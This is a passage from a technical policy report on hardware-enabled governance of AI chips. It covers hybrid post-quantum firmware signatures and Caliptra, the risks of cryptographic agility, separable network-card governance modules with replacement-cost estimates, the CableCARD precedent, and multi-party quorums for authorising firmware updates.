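The benefit depends on the two algorithms failing independently. One discovery might break both if they rely on the same kind of mathematics. The two private keys also need to be stored separately, because an intruder can take both if they are on the same signing machine. A bug in the ROM code that reads the firmware file could let an attacker bypass both checks.

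Hybrids also have drawbacks. According to Poschmann, the second check doubles start-up time with ML-DSA, but France, Germany and others require hybrids anyway. Barker and colleagues warn that a hybrid adds complexity and may lead to a second transition when standards bodies disallow the older algorithm. Some systems will avoid that transition by continuing to check both signatures. This is probably the sensible choice for a boot ROM, where removing the old check may be impossible, because a broken ECDSA check does no harm as long as the chip still requires the other signature.

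### What Caliptra supports, and where it is in use

Caliptra is a block of circuits and firmware that chip makers can build into their chips. In version 2.1, the manufacturer and the chip's owner each sign every firmware file twice, once with ECDSA and once with either LMS or ML-DSA. The file format reserves enough space for ML-DSA even when the manufacturer uses LMS, which needs only about a third as much.

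Caliptra also saves fuses by storing one 384-bit hash of the whole list of the manufacturer's keys instead of a hash of each key. The list comes with the firmware file, and the ROM checks it against the stored hash.

Two fuses select between LMS and ML-DSA, one for each algorithm, and only one should be set. Since nobody can reset a fuse, and the stored hash covers the keys for the chosen algorithm, a manufacturer probably can't switch algorithms on a finished chip. Caliptra gives a chip maker a choice before sale, but after sale the protection comes mostly from having two signatures. According to CHIPS Alliance, an earlier version, 1.1, has a fuse that selects either ECDSA alone or ECDSA with LMS. In principle, a manufacturer could sell the chip set to ECDSA alone and burn the fuse later to add the LMS check, as long as it had included LMS keys from the start.

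New algorithms also bring new hardware flaws. In *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh reported a side-channel attack on Caliptra's ML-DSA circuits.

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the Caliptra project and intend it for data-centre processors, GPUs and storage drives, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025). SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, based on conversations with engineers, predicted that Microsoft and Google would require Caliptra in all the main types of chip they buy for their data centres. If they did, most makers of AI chips would have a strong reason to adopt it.

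A company can support Caliptra without shipping it, though, and accounts of current AI chips describe other roots of trust. *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* compares NVIDIA's Hopper design with Google's TPU v5p, which relies on Google's own Titan security chip. According to dotmagazine (2026), the H100 signs reports with an identity that NVIDIA burns into it during manufacture. Axiado does offer Caliptra, but as an option in a chip that controls a server, not in an AI accelerator. A regulator who wants to rely on Caliptra's post-quantum signatures should therefore ask the manufacturer whether a particular chip contains Caliptra, which version it has and how the fuses are set.

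### When choice is the weakness

The main objection to cryptographic agility is that every additional algorithm gives an attacker another target. Suppose a chip and a verifier both support an old algorithm and a new one, and choose between them at the start of each exchange. In a downgrade attack, someone who controls the connection, as the chip's owner usually does, can remove the new algorithm from the chip's list of options. The chip then appears to support only the old algorithm, so the exchange uses the weaker protection.

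The standard defence is to have the two sides authenticate the list, so that any change to it becomes visible. But authentication also needs an algorithm, and Housley warns that if a protocol allows only one for this purpose, it will eventually become weak. An attacker who can break it can then influence the choice of all the others. More simply, the verifier can stop accepting the old algorithm, but as with old keys, this cuts off honest owners who update late. In Housley's experience, people who run servers are reluctant to do this, and flawed algorithms stay in use for far too long.

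Administrators can also choose a weak algorithm without any attacker interfering. After researchers published BEAST, an attack on the protocol that protects web traffic, many sites turned off modern algorithms and went back to older, clearly weaker ones. They could do that only because the old algorithms were still available.

Rarely used code is another risk. If a chip supports five algorithms and uses one, few people will notice a bug in the other four. Housley recommends measuring which algorithms people use and removing the rest in later releases. A manufacturer can follow that advice for firmware but not for a boot ROM, where a backup algorithm may sit unused for years before an emergency makes it the only protection. Start-up self-tests, which some systems already run on their cryptography, would catch a circuit that has stopped working, but they are less likely to catch a design mistake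 that appears only when an attacker supplies a carefully malformed signature.

### One versioned suite at a time

A system can get the benefits of agility without most of these risks by removing the choice of algorithms. Each version of the system uses exactly one set of algorithms, called a suite, and moving to the next version permanently disables the previous one. According to Housley, tying the algorithms to a version number helps because the two sides have nothing to negotiate and administrators can't choose a bad setting.

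On a chip, a counter like the one for rollback protection could record the current suite. A boot ROM with three suites might work like this:

| Suite | Signatures required | Step from the previous suite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ECDSA | None |
| 2 | ECDSA and LMS | Adds a check |
| 3 | LMS and ML-DSA | Adds one check and removes another |

The step from suite 1 to suite 2 can't make forgery easier, because anyone who can forge both signatures could already have forged the ECDSA signature alone. Making this step permanent therefore doesn't weaken security. The step to suite 3 removes the ECDSA check. If that step were permanent and researchers later found serious flaws in both LMS and ML-DSA, the manufacturer would want to restore ECDSA but couldn't. A cautious designer would therefore make a step permanent only if it adds checks.

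Each added check increases the risk that a chip will reject genuine firmware. If the manufacturer moved its chips to suite 2 and then lost the LMS private key and had no spare, it could never update them again.

Versioned suites are also slow to deploy. If an algorithm in the only suite breaks, somebody has to specify a new suite, build it and get owners to install it. The first Wi-Fi standard had a single encryption method, WEP, which proved very weak. Replacing it took a very large effort, partly because designers had built other details of the protocol around it. Housley reports that the move from SHA-1 to its successor, SHA-256, took more than five years from specification to widespread use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that displacing a whole generation of AI chips would take a similar time, 3.7 to 7.9 years. A few chip makers and large cloud companies could probably move faster than the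 entire internet, but if they didn't, changing the algorithm would save little time over changing the hardware.

A versioned suite also can't contain an algorithm that nobody had invented when the manufacturer made the ROM. Owners can refuse to switch suites, as with any other update. An operating licence could require the switch, but only while the firmware that checks licences is genuine, and anyone who breaks suite 1 can forge that firmware. The switch therefore has to happen before anyone can break suite 1. Housley says that algorithms rarely fail without warning, so a manufacturer would often have time. However, such warnings usually come from published research, and a government with a secret quantum computer would have no reason to publish.

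It seems better for the manufacturer to have the boot ROM require two unrelated signatures from the first day of sale than to depend on a later step. Every start-up then tests both checks. Barker and colleagues similarly suggest using the most conservative versions of algorithms in hardware that nobody can update. Versioned suites make more sense in the firmware above the ROM, where the manufacturer can add new algorithms and delete old code.

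Many failures can be fixed without a new algorithm. Housley observes that the algorithm usually remains strong and the flaw is in how a protocol uses it. A chip might sign its location report correctly with ML-DSA but leave out the verifier's random number, which would let its owner replay an old report. The fix would be to correct the report format, since replacing ML-DSA would still allow the replay.

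## Putting the mechanism on a replaceable module

New firmware, keys and algorithms all need some permanent hardware to accept them. If that hardware is flawed, somebody has to replace a part, and the cost depends on which part. A designer can prepare for this by putting the governance logic on a separable module instead of on the expensive AI chip.

A design is separable if a technician can replace the faulty part and then put the same AI chip back into service, even after a few hours of downtime.

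### Six places for the mechanism

| Placement | What it can observe | Who can make it | What replacement involves | Separable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block on the main die | Potentially everything in the chip | The accelerator's designer | A new accelerator | No |
| Chiplet in the same package | The data it handles, such as the contents of memory | The accelerator's designer with a memory or packaging company | In practice, a new package, including the AI chip | No |
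| Soldered security chip | Start-up firmware and signals on the board, but not the workload | A security-chip company with the board's maker | Workshop repair, or a new board | Barely |
| Network card | Traffic to and from other servers, and possibly the accelerator's memory | Several companies, including large cloud providers | A new card and a server shutdown | Yes |
| Server management module | Power use and the state of the board, and possibly the accelerator's memory | Server makers and third parties | A new plug-in module | Yes |
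| External device on the network link | Traffic entering and leaving the data centre | Third parties, largely from existing parts | A new device and a network interruption | Yes |

The placements that fail the test let a mechanism observe the chip's work most closely. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each NVIDIA GPU contains 10 to 40 small processors, some of which run a control system with access to everything in the GPU. Some kinds of control are possible only on the main die, not on a plug-in card. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes circuits that slow AI work by restricting the chip's cache, the small, fast memory that feeds its calculations. In simulations, restricting one cache resource to an eighth of its normal level slowed some operations by up to 80%. The design is based on the assumption that nobody can alter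 the hardware on the chip. Unalterable hardware would keep attackers out, but it would also stop the manufacturer from correcting a mistake after sale.

A chiplet is a small piece of silicon that shares a package with the main chip. Memory makers are trying to add processors to high-bandwidth memory, the memory stacked beside the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne like this option because such a processor could take snapshots of the model and check a sample of the AI chip's calculations. But the manufacturer bonds the memory and the AI chip into one package, so a permanent fault in the memory's processor would usually mean scrapping both.

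A soldered chip is a borderline case. A workshop can remove one and fit another, but each board has to leave its server and the heat can damage neighbouring parts. This is practical for a few boards but probably not for 100,000. If the security chip is on the server's main board and the accelerator has its own board, the owner can replace the whole main board instead.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes an external device, separate from the accelerators, for the link between a data centre and the outside world. It hashes the data that enters and leaves, and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The verifier can later choose some of those hashes and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared computations. The device also rewrites details of the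 traffic, such as timing and port numbers, that the operator could use to hide messages.

The design doesn't need any processor that both sides trust. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibres, so the operator can check with its own equipment that the verifier receives only the correct hashes. Cankaya and colleagues prefer this design because a capable adversary could hide changes in a chip during design or manufacture, and nobody could patch those changes afterwards.

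An external device can monitor results leaving the building, but not the computation itself. It also can't detect whether someone has removed accelerators from the building, so it suits a treaty on AI development better than export control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the same trade-off for network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a link. Tapping the connections between a chip and its memory would be very difficult, while taps on network cards or switches are easier to install but capture less. Even these taps would have to record samples, because a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds.

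### Why FlexHEG's designers favour the network card

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising component for third parties to modify. It lies on the main route between accelerators in different servers, so it can monitor how they share a large training run. It can also encrypt the data it sends, and many modern cards already have programmable processors and circuits for encryption. A network card is typically simpler than a server's main processor, so an attacker has fewer places to look for flaws. Amazon uses its own network cards as a security boundary between customers.

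The card also has practical advantages. Different companies can make cards for the same accelerator, as Amazon does for NVIDIA's NVL72 systems, and a designer can add a new card late in an accelerator's development or fit one to an existing machine. Designing a card that treats the accelerator as a black box requires less information from the accelerator's designer. By contrast, building security blocks into the main die takes considerable work by the leading accelerator companies, as Petrie acknowledges.

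These arguments are mainly about security and quick deployment, but a separate card also makes repair easier. If the boot ROM in the card's guarantee processor has a flaw, the owner can replace the card and keep the accelerator.

The server management module is even easier to replace because it plugs in. The industry standard for it, DC-SCM, lets operators replace it without replacing the main board, for example when a security problem requires new hardware. But the module isn't on the main data path, so an attacker can more easily feed it false readings. Petrie and Aarne suggest using less disruptive components like this one if data-centre operators offer little help. Large cloud companies have their own network protocols and custom cards, and replacing those with FlexHEG versions would probably be possible but costly.

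### Binding the module to the chip

A part that is easy to replace is also easier to detach, imitate or bypass. Commercial chips are already vulnerable to physical attacks, and a separable module adds to this vulnerability because it must be removable without damage. The chip therefore needs some way to depend on the module.

Paired keys protect against imitation modules. Each time the AI chip starts, it sends the module a random number and works only if the module signs that number with the right key. In the strictest version, the factory burns the hash of one module's public key into the chip's fuses. The chip then rejects legitimate replacements as well as imitations, so the module fails the separability test even though anyone can pull it out by hand.

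The chip could instead accept any module with a certificate from an approved maker. A new module would then work immediately, but so would old modules with the flaw, because their certificates are still valid. To exclude them, the chip needs a counter for the module's hardware generation, similar to the rollback counter for firmware, and the owner has to be made to advance it. The certificate check and the counter are both on the AI chip. If either has a mistake in fixed circuits, the flaw is permanent in the chip that the module was supposed to keep in service.

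**Passing all data through the module** protects against detachment, because an accelerator can't send or receive data without it. Petrie and Aarne call such a module an interlock. The interlock can encrypt all outgoing data so that only other approved interlocks can read it. However, a replacement has to match the surrounding network's speed and protocols, so the owner may need a new interlock whenever the network gets faster, even if the governance logic is sound.

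This binding works only if data has no other route. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other accelerators over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between chips, compared with 128 over the connection that leads to the wider network. NVLink traffic doesn't pass through the network card, so the owner could keep a workload within a group of accelerators joined by NVLink and mostly avoid the card. The card could still inspect the accelerator's memory directly, but when Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, NVIDIA's confidential computing blocked other companies' devices from doing so. The NVLink connections are part of the AI chip, so replacing the card won't help if the designers overlook them and firmware can't close them.

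**A tamper-evident enclosure** around the accelerator and the module shows whether somebody has interfered with the connection between them. But replacing the module means opening the enclosure, and Petrie and Aarne would prefer one that nobody can open after it is closed. In one variant, sensors derive a secret key from the electrical properties of the enclosure's wall. Opening the enclosure destroys the key, even during a repair, so the repaired unit would need a new enclosure, key and certificate.

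A stricter enclosure permanently disables the accelerator if its sensors detect tampering. Legitimate repairs then require an authorised way to switch off the sensors, which attackers would also try to use. A faulty sensor could also permanently disable a chip that nobody had tampered with.

For a module that people expect to replace, the most practical choice is probably an ordinary seal that an inspector breaks and renews during the repair. Seals can have flaws too (Petrie and Aarne mention that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated), but the owner can fit a better one without replacing the accelerator. The external device relies on a similar arrangement for the whole building. Cankaya and colleagues assume that physical monitoring keeps all traffic on the links that pass through the device.

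### What a replacement would cost

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 accelerators, eight to a server, and the governance hardware has a flaw that no update can fix. The comparison below uses round numbers chosen for illustration, not market prices:

- An accelerator costs $35,000. A network card costs $2,000, with one for each accelerator. A management module costs $500, with one for each server.
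- A technician costs $100 an hour and needs half an hour for a card or management module, or one hour for an accelerator.
- Replacing a card or management module puts the accelerators it serves out of use for 12 hours. Replacing an accelerator takes 24 hours. Each lost accelerator-hour costs $3.

| Cost in millions of dollars | Management modules | Network cards | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
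| Parts | 6.3 | 200.0 | 3,500.0 |
| Labour | 0.6 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Downtime | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Total | 10.5 | 208.6 | 3,517.2 |

Replacing the accelerators costs about 17 times as much as replacing the network cards. This ratio overstates the difference if the accelerators are old, because their owner would soon have bought new ones anyway. If they have lost half their value, replacing them costs about $1.77 billion, or 8.5 times as much as replacing the cards. Leaving all the accelerators idle for a week during the card replacement would cost $50 million, which is small compared with the difference between the two options.

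The example leaves out the cost of designing a corrected part. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an open-source guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years to design, which is small compared with these totals. A corrected accelerator would also take years to replace the faulty generation.

Even replacing the cards is expensive, at about 6% of the price of the accelerators. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers could accept a cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases and 5% if regulations required it. A regulator would find it much harder to demand $3.5 billion of new accelerators to correct a location report and would more likely leave the flaw unfixed, so the main benefit of a separable module may be that the repair happens at all.

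### Showing that the old modules are gone

A receipt for 100,000 new cards doesn't prove that anyone installed them. An inspector can check a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the accelerators still have the old card, the chance of finding at least one in *k* checks is about

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Cankaya and colleagues use this formula for sampling records of network traffic, but it also works for cards. If 1,000 of the 100,000 accelerators have old cards, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding one. If only 100 do, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks. At an assumed $300 per check, that costs $900,000, less than half a percent of the cost of the new cards. If only ten do, the same chance of finding one requires about 26,000 checks and nearly $8 million. How thorough the inspection should be depends on the rule. Missing a hundred accelerators is unlikely to matter for a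 limit on the largest training runs, but it could matter for export control.

The inspector has to choose the sample from a complete list of chips, and the owner must not know the choice in advance. Even then, the result is valid only for the day of the visit. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggling case in which a shell company installed 2,400 AI chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. An owner could similarly fit new cards for an inspection and put the old ones back afterwards.

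Collecting and destroying the old cards would prevent this. The inspector could compare their serial numbers with sales records, and verifiers could reject the keys of any missing cards. That would be enough for a mechanism that only reports. If the module is meant to disable the chip, the chip itself must reject the old card. Otherwise, a missing card could keep an accelerator running indefinitely.

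Smuggled accelerators won't be available for replacement or inspection. An operating licence that requires the new hardware could stop them from running, unless the flaw is in the part that checks licences.

### What CableCARD gained and cost

Pay television operators also have to protect a device in the home of someone who may want to cheat. If they keep their decryption secrets on a removable card and pirates break the card, they can send subscribers new cards without replacing their boxes. They also have an advantage over an AI regulator because they scramble the signal themselves, so they can change the keys to make the old cards stop working without inspecting anyone's home.

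The United States made a separable security module compulsory for cable television, but mainly to promote competition. In 1998 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) told operators to offer the security function separately from the set-top box, so that customers could buy a box from another company. The resulting module was the CableCARD. The FCC also prohibited operators from supplying new boxes with built-in security. This rule, known as the integration ban, took effect in July 2007 after two postponements.

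Before that, the cable and electronics industries disagreed about the cost. According to the FCC's *Second Report and Order* (2005), the cable industry estimated that a box with a separate card would cost $72 to $93 more than an integrated one. Electronics companies expected the card itself to cost $15 to $19 at first and less later. They also expected savings from being able to physically replace the security circuits, and the same argument applies to a separable module on an AI chip.

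The retail market stayed small. Cablefax reported that by late 2015 the nine largest operators had supplied about 618,000 cards for customers' own devices, compared with some 54 million for boxes the operators provided. The FCC's *Report and Order* (2020) concluded that demand had never developed as anticipated and attributed part of the later decline to operators' apps.

Nearly all the cost therefore fell on boxes whose users gained little from the card. Representative Gene Green, who co-authored the repeal, put the cost to consumers at more than $1 billion over seven years, according to Lightwave's *STELAR! Congress Dumps CableCARD Rule*. NCTA, the cable industry's association, claims it was billions. Both wanted the rule gone, but the 2005 estimates are similar. For 54 million boxes, the cards alone would have cost $0.8 billion to $1.0 billion, and the full cost difference between separate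 and integrated boxes would have been $3.9 billion to $5.0 billion.

Opponents also said that the ban unfairly singled out cable companies. *The Battle over Cable Boxes* (Scherer, 2014) notes that the two big satellite operators and AT&T's television service were exempt. Supporters replied that cable companies would neglect the cards if their own boxes didn't need them. In 2013 a court struck down the CableCARD standard because it was tied to other rules that the FCC had no authority to make. Congress then repealed the integration ban in a law on satellite television, effective 4 December 2015. Operators still had to offer separable security, but the FCC's *Commercial Availability of Navigation Devices* (2016) kept an exception where separation would jeopardise security.

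The CableCARD is weak evidence against separable modules as a means of repair, since the FCC judged it mainly by how many people bought their own boxes. A card costing $15 or more is also a large addition to a cheap television box, while an AI server needs a network card anyway, and the accelerator that card protects is far more expensive.

The dispute over a software alternative is more relevant. In 2005 the FCC postponed the integration ban by a year because cable companies were developing security software that boxes could download, which was expected to offer the same benefits without the cost of a card. Ten years later, an FCC advisory committee was still presenting two rival proposals for it. AI companies could likewise argue that updatable firmware makes a separate module unnecessary. Updates could fix most software bugs, but not flaws in the hardware that accepts them.

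Incentives could be a problem too. TiVo, which sold its own video recorders, told the FCC that cable operators had no economic reason to make the cards work well in competitors' devices. NVIDIA sells both accelerators and network cards, so it might have just as little reason to support a governance module from another company.

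## Who may authorise an update

A chip accepts an update when an approved party has signed it. A party that can fix a location check this way can also weaken it or add surveillance. If the firmware controls whether the chip runs, that party can also switch the chip off. Petrie and colleagues warn that whoever sets the rules can very cheaply exert great power over how people use the chips.

The update authority is the party or parties whose signatures make a chip accept new firmware or rules. It has much more power if an operating licence requires owners to install whatever it signs than if owners can refuse.

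### Four kinds of update authority

| Update authority | Speed of repair | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer alone | Fast, because one company writes and signs the repair | An insider or a government obtains its signature |
| One government | Fast, if the manufacturer cooperates | The government uses the chips against foreign owners |
| The chip's owner | As fast as the owner wants | A dishonest owner keeps the flaw |
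| Quorum | Slower, because several parties must agree | Some members collude, or enough of them refuse to sign |

Today the manufacturer usually authorises updates. It knows the design best and can repair a bug without negotiating with anyone, but it also has to obey the law where it operates. In 2016 Apple was in dispute with the FBI, which had pushed for backdoor access to iPhones after a mass shooting in San Bernardino. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* recalls that Apple's head, Tim Cook, objected furiously. An iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed, so a demand for weakened software is also a demand for Apple's signature. A government could make the same demand of an AI chip maker. It wouldn't need to steal the signing key if it could order the company to use it, and a chip can't distinguish a signature given under orders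 from a voluntary one.

Governments can also take an interest in who runs such a company. NVIDIA's board reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 23 November 2026 after hearing from senior US officials, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. An independent investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him was still under way. The article doesn't mention signing keys, but a company whose signature controls chips in many countries should expect attention from several governments.

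Giving one government the authority to approve updates fits export control, where that government already makes the rules. Foreign buyers then have to worry about its future policies as well as its present ones. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule requiring licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, as CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports. Export licences control where chips may go, but if the chips also needed US licences to operate, a similar decision could stop machines that a Malaysian company had bought years earlier.

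One way to limit this power is to let a chip run with a licence from any one of several governments, so that it would stop only if all of them refused. But a single government could then keep smuggled chips running.

If only the owner can authorise updates, no outsider can abuse them. This works for a company that wants to prove something to its customers, but not for export control, where the owner may be the suspected evader.

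A quorum is a rule that at least *k* of *n* named parties must sign an update before a chip accepts it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024) already proposed that several parties jointly sign regular firmware updates. The signers should answer to different governments, because if they were all companies in one country, its government could compel all of them.

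### Why foreign buyers suspect a backdoor

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip designed for Chinese customers under US export rules. In a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also said US AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. The regulator asked NVIDIA for an explanation and supporting documents.

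NVIDIA responded days later with a blog post and put a Chinese version on WeChat, according to Jiahui Huang's *Nvidia Reiterates Its Chips Don't Have Back Doors*. The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denies that NVIDIA's chips have any of the three. It compares a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, and objects that such controls create a single point of failure. Requiring a quorum of signatures would partly answer that objection, because one stolen or compelled signature would no longer be enough to authorise an update. But the code that counts the signatures could still have a flaw that lets anyone bypass the quorum.

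Despite the denial, Chinese authorities had by 12 August urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government or national-security work, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). China also has its own chip makers to support, so security may not have been the only reason.

No assurance or document can completely settle how a chip with updatable firmware will behave, because the manufacturer can sign a different release after an inspector has examined the current one. A buyer therefore has to trust whoever will be signing updates in five years' time.

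NVIDIA's post distinguishes hardware kill switches from "optional software features, controlled by the user". But an optional feature can become compulsory after sale. NVIDIA's location check began as an optional update, and neoclouds outside the United States will now have to use it. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the company hasn't said how it will enforce this or what the penalties are. Making the check compulsory required new conditions for customers but no new firmware, so a quorum for firmware updates wouldn't have prevented it.

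### How a chip counts approvals

In the update process that Petrie and Aarne propose for FlexHEG, the guarantee processor stores a list of authorised parties and their public keys. When an update arrives with its signatures, the processor does the following:

1. It computes the hash of the new firmware.
2. It ignores any signature from a party that isn't on the list.
3. It ignores further signatures from a party it has already counted, so that nobody can vote twice.
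4. It checks each remaining signature against the hash and that party's public key.
5. It accepts the update once *k* different parties have valid signatures. If the signatures run out before that, it rejects the update.

In this simple version, signatures don't expire. Suppose three of five parties must sign, two sign a release in 2027, and the parties then abandon it because it has a bug. The release stays one signature short of approval for years. The two signers can't withdraw their approval, so anyone who obtains a third signature can install the old release on every chip whose rollback counter still allows it. A deadline in the signed file would prevent this if the chip has a trustworthy clock.

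The required number of signatures can also depend on the change. For example, a new value in a parameter file might need three of five signatures, and new firmware might need four. An update can change the quorum by adding or removing parties or by changing *k*. States need such updates to admit a new member or replace a stolen key, but they can undermine the other rules. If three parties are enough to change the quorum, they can lower the requirement for new firmware from four signatures to three and then install whatever they like. Changing the quorum should therefore need at least as many signatures as any other kind of update.

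Anyone can check a signature, so proving that a party signed an update is easy. Proving that it didn't sign one is much harder, and Petrie and Aarne think this would probably require evidence from every device that holds the party's private key.

### What a quorum can impose and block

If an update needs signatures from *k* of *n* parties, any *k* of them can impose it without the others' consent. Any *n* − *k* + 1 parties can block it, because their refusal leaves only *k* − 1 to sign. The third part of the FlexHEG series, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which covers agreements between states, gives the blocking number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. For example, if four of five parties must sign, one refusal still leaves the four signatures needed.

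The choice of *k* is a trade-off between failing to install good updates and installing bad ones. The table below assumes that the parties behave independently, that each signs a sound repair in time with probability 0.9, and that a thief has each party's key with probability 0.05. These probabilities are illustrative.

| Quorum | Parties who can impose a change | Parties who can block one | Chance that a sound repair passes | Chance that a forged update passes |
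|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.05 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.991 | 0.0012 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.919 | 0.00003 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.590 | 0.0000003 |

For the 3-of-5 quorum, the chance that a sound repair passes is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five parties sign:

10 × 0.9<sup>3</sup> × 0.1<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.9<sup>4</sup> × 0.1 + 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.991

Forgeries and failed repairs are both less likely with a 3-of-5 quorum than with a single signer. Requiring a fourth signature makes a forgery about 39 times less likely but failed repairs about nine times as common. If all five must sign, about four in ten sound repairs fail to pass in time. That might be tolerable for new rules, but it is a poor way to fix urgent security bugs.

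Parties in the same bloc don't decide independently. Suppose three of the five parties are allies who always sign or refuse together, and the other two do the same. Each bloc independently signs a sound repair with probability 0.9. A 3-of-5 quorum then passes the repair whenever the larger bloc agrees, so its chance of success falls from 0.991 to 0.9. A 4-of-5 quorum needs both blocs, so its chance falls from 0.919 to 0.81. A 5-of-5 quorum also needs both, but its chance rises from 0.590 to 0.81 because it now depends on two independent decisions instead of five.

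Thefts can be linked in the same way. If the three allies store their keys in the same kind of device and one flaw exposes all three, the chance of a forged 3-of-5 update rises from 0.0012 to at least 0.05. A single probability for each party also leaves out politics, since a state might sign 99 routine repairs but refuse the hundredth because the flaw benefits it.

### Why major states will want a veto

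Powerful states are unlikely to accept a 3-of-5 quorum, even if it looks best in theory. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that states with enough votes could make a rule that slows a type of chip or AI model used mostly by one rival. They might do so over a political quarrel, or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. A major state would therefore want enough votes to block new rules on its own.

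Weighted voting doesn't remove the problem. If an agreement has 100 votes and a change needs 67, a state needs 34 votes to block it on its own, so at most two states can have a veto. Giving three states a veto would require raising the threshold to at least 68 votes, and giving five states a veto would require at least 81.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a basic arrangement in which every approver must sign an update. The approvers would be a small group of major states or blocs, and smaller states could share a seat. New restrictions would need broad agreement, which protects against abuse. But the approver least worried about a risk would decide whether the others could act on it, and negotiations would take longer as the group grew.

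### When a state blocks the repair

The hardest case for a quorum is a state that secretly finds a flaw and uses it to free a very large number of its chips from the rules. The other states eventually notice and propose a repair. If every approver has to sign, the first state can block the repair by not signing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that this state could become the only one the rules don't bind. That risk alone might stop other states from joining.

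Even an approved repair might not solve the problem. The state exploiting the flaw wouldn't willingly install it, and if the flaw affects the licence check, nobody could force it to. The repair would stop anyone else from using the flaw but wouldn't restore control over the chips already freed. If the rule was a limit on training compute, the other states would still have to obey it while their rival trained larger models. They would also want to relax the limit for themselves, but the same state could veto that.

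Forced updates can make matters worse. In the basic arrangement, each firmware version expires. A state that has freed its own chips from this limit could refuse to sign any new version, and everyone else's chips would stop working when the current one expired.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, should be able to extend the current version. An extension keeps the chips running but doesn't repair the flaw, because the extended version still contains it.

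Extensions create further opportunities to cheat. If one signature is enough, a state could agree to a stricter version and then secretly extend the old one for some of its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with only three approvers, two can refuse to extend and make demands of the third. Another proposal is to keep each approver's private key in a tamper-protected device that numbers everything it signs, so that nobody can secretly approve two conflicting versions. How exactly this would work is still an open research question.

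A simple model in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* helps show why the blocked repair matters. Count the value of keeping the agreement as 1. Let *V* be the value of winning an AI race, *c* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *w* the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Both losing and catastrophe count as 0. Breaking the agreement is then unattractive if

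*V*(1 − *c*)*w* < 1

With *V* = 1.5 and *c* = 0.1, the agreement holds as long as *w* is below about 0.74. If the others can respond at once, *w* may be close to 0.5, and breaking the agreement is worth about 0.68. If a blocked repair keeps the others bound by the rules long enough for *w* to rise to 0.9, breaking the agreement is worth about 1.2, and a state that cares only about this calculation would break it.

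The model is crude. It treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concedes is unrealistic, and small changes in *V* make a large difference. It still supports the proposal's preference for agreements in which the chips report on their use but don't enforce rules. If one state cheats under such an agreement, the others can drop their own limits immediately without anyone's signature. But the agreement can also collapse suddenly, because everyone has unrestricted chips ready for a race.

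### Baseline rules that nobody can revoke

A veto protects states from each other but does little for a company or individual whose chips all the governments want to restrict. The FlexHEG proposals therefore include a baseline ruleset, a minimal set of permitted uses that no later update can remove. If the chip's firmware expires or its owner can't get a licence, the chip keeps working, but only for those uses.

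The baseline could allow any computation on a small group of chips with a slow connection to the outside world. Malicious actors can probably obtain that much computing power anyway, so banning it would achieve little. The baseline could also allow workloads that the authorities have approved as safe, such as running a certain AI model with its safeguards in place.

A baseline that remains usable after firmware expires limits abuse by any update authority, including a unanimous one. It also makes quorums without vetoes easier to accept, because a state that loses a vote can let its firmware expire and use the baseline. If the baseline covered most everyday uses, expired versions might not need to be extended. Major states would still be unlikely to accept indefinite exclusion from frontier AI development.

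The drawback is that nobody can force owners to repair the baseline. Expiry normally makes owners install repairs, but when the current version expires, the chip falls back to the baseline. Suppose the baseline allows groups of up to 16 chips, and a bug in the check on outside connections lets an owner join 1,000 of these groups into one cluster of 16,000 chips. The quorum can publish a corrected baseline, but an owner who wants the large cluster can let the current version expire and keep the faulty baseline.

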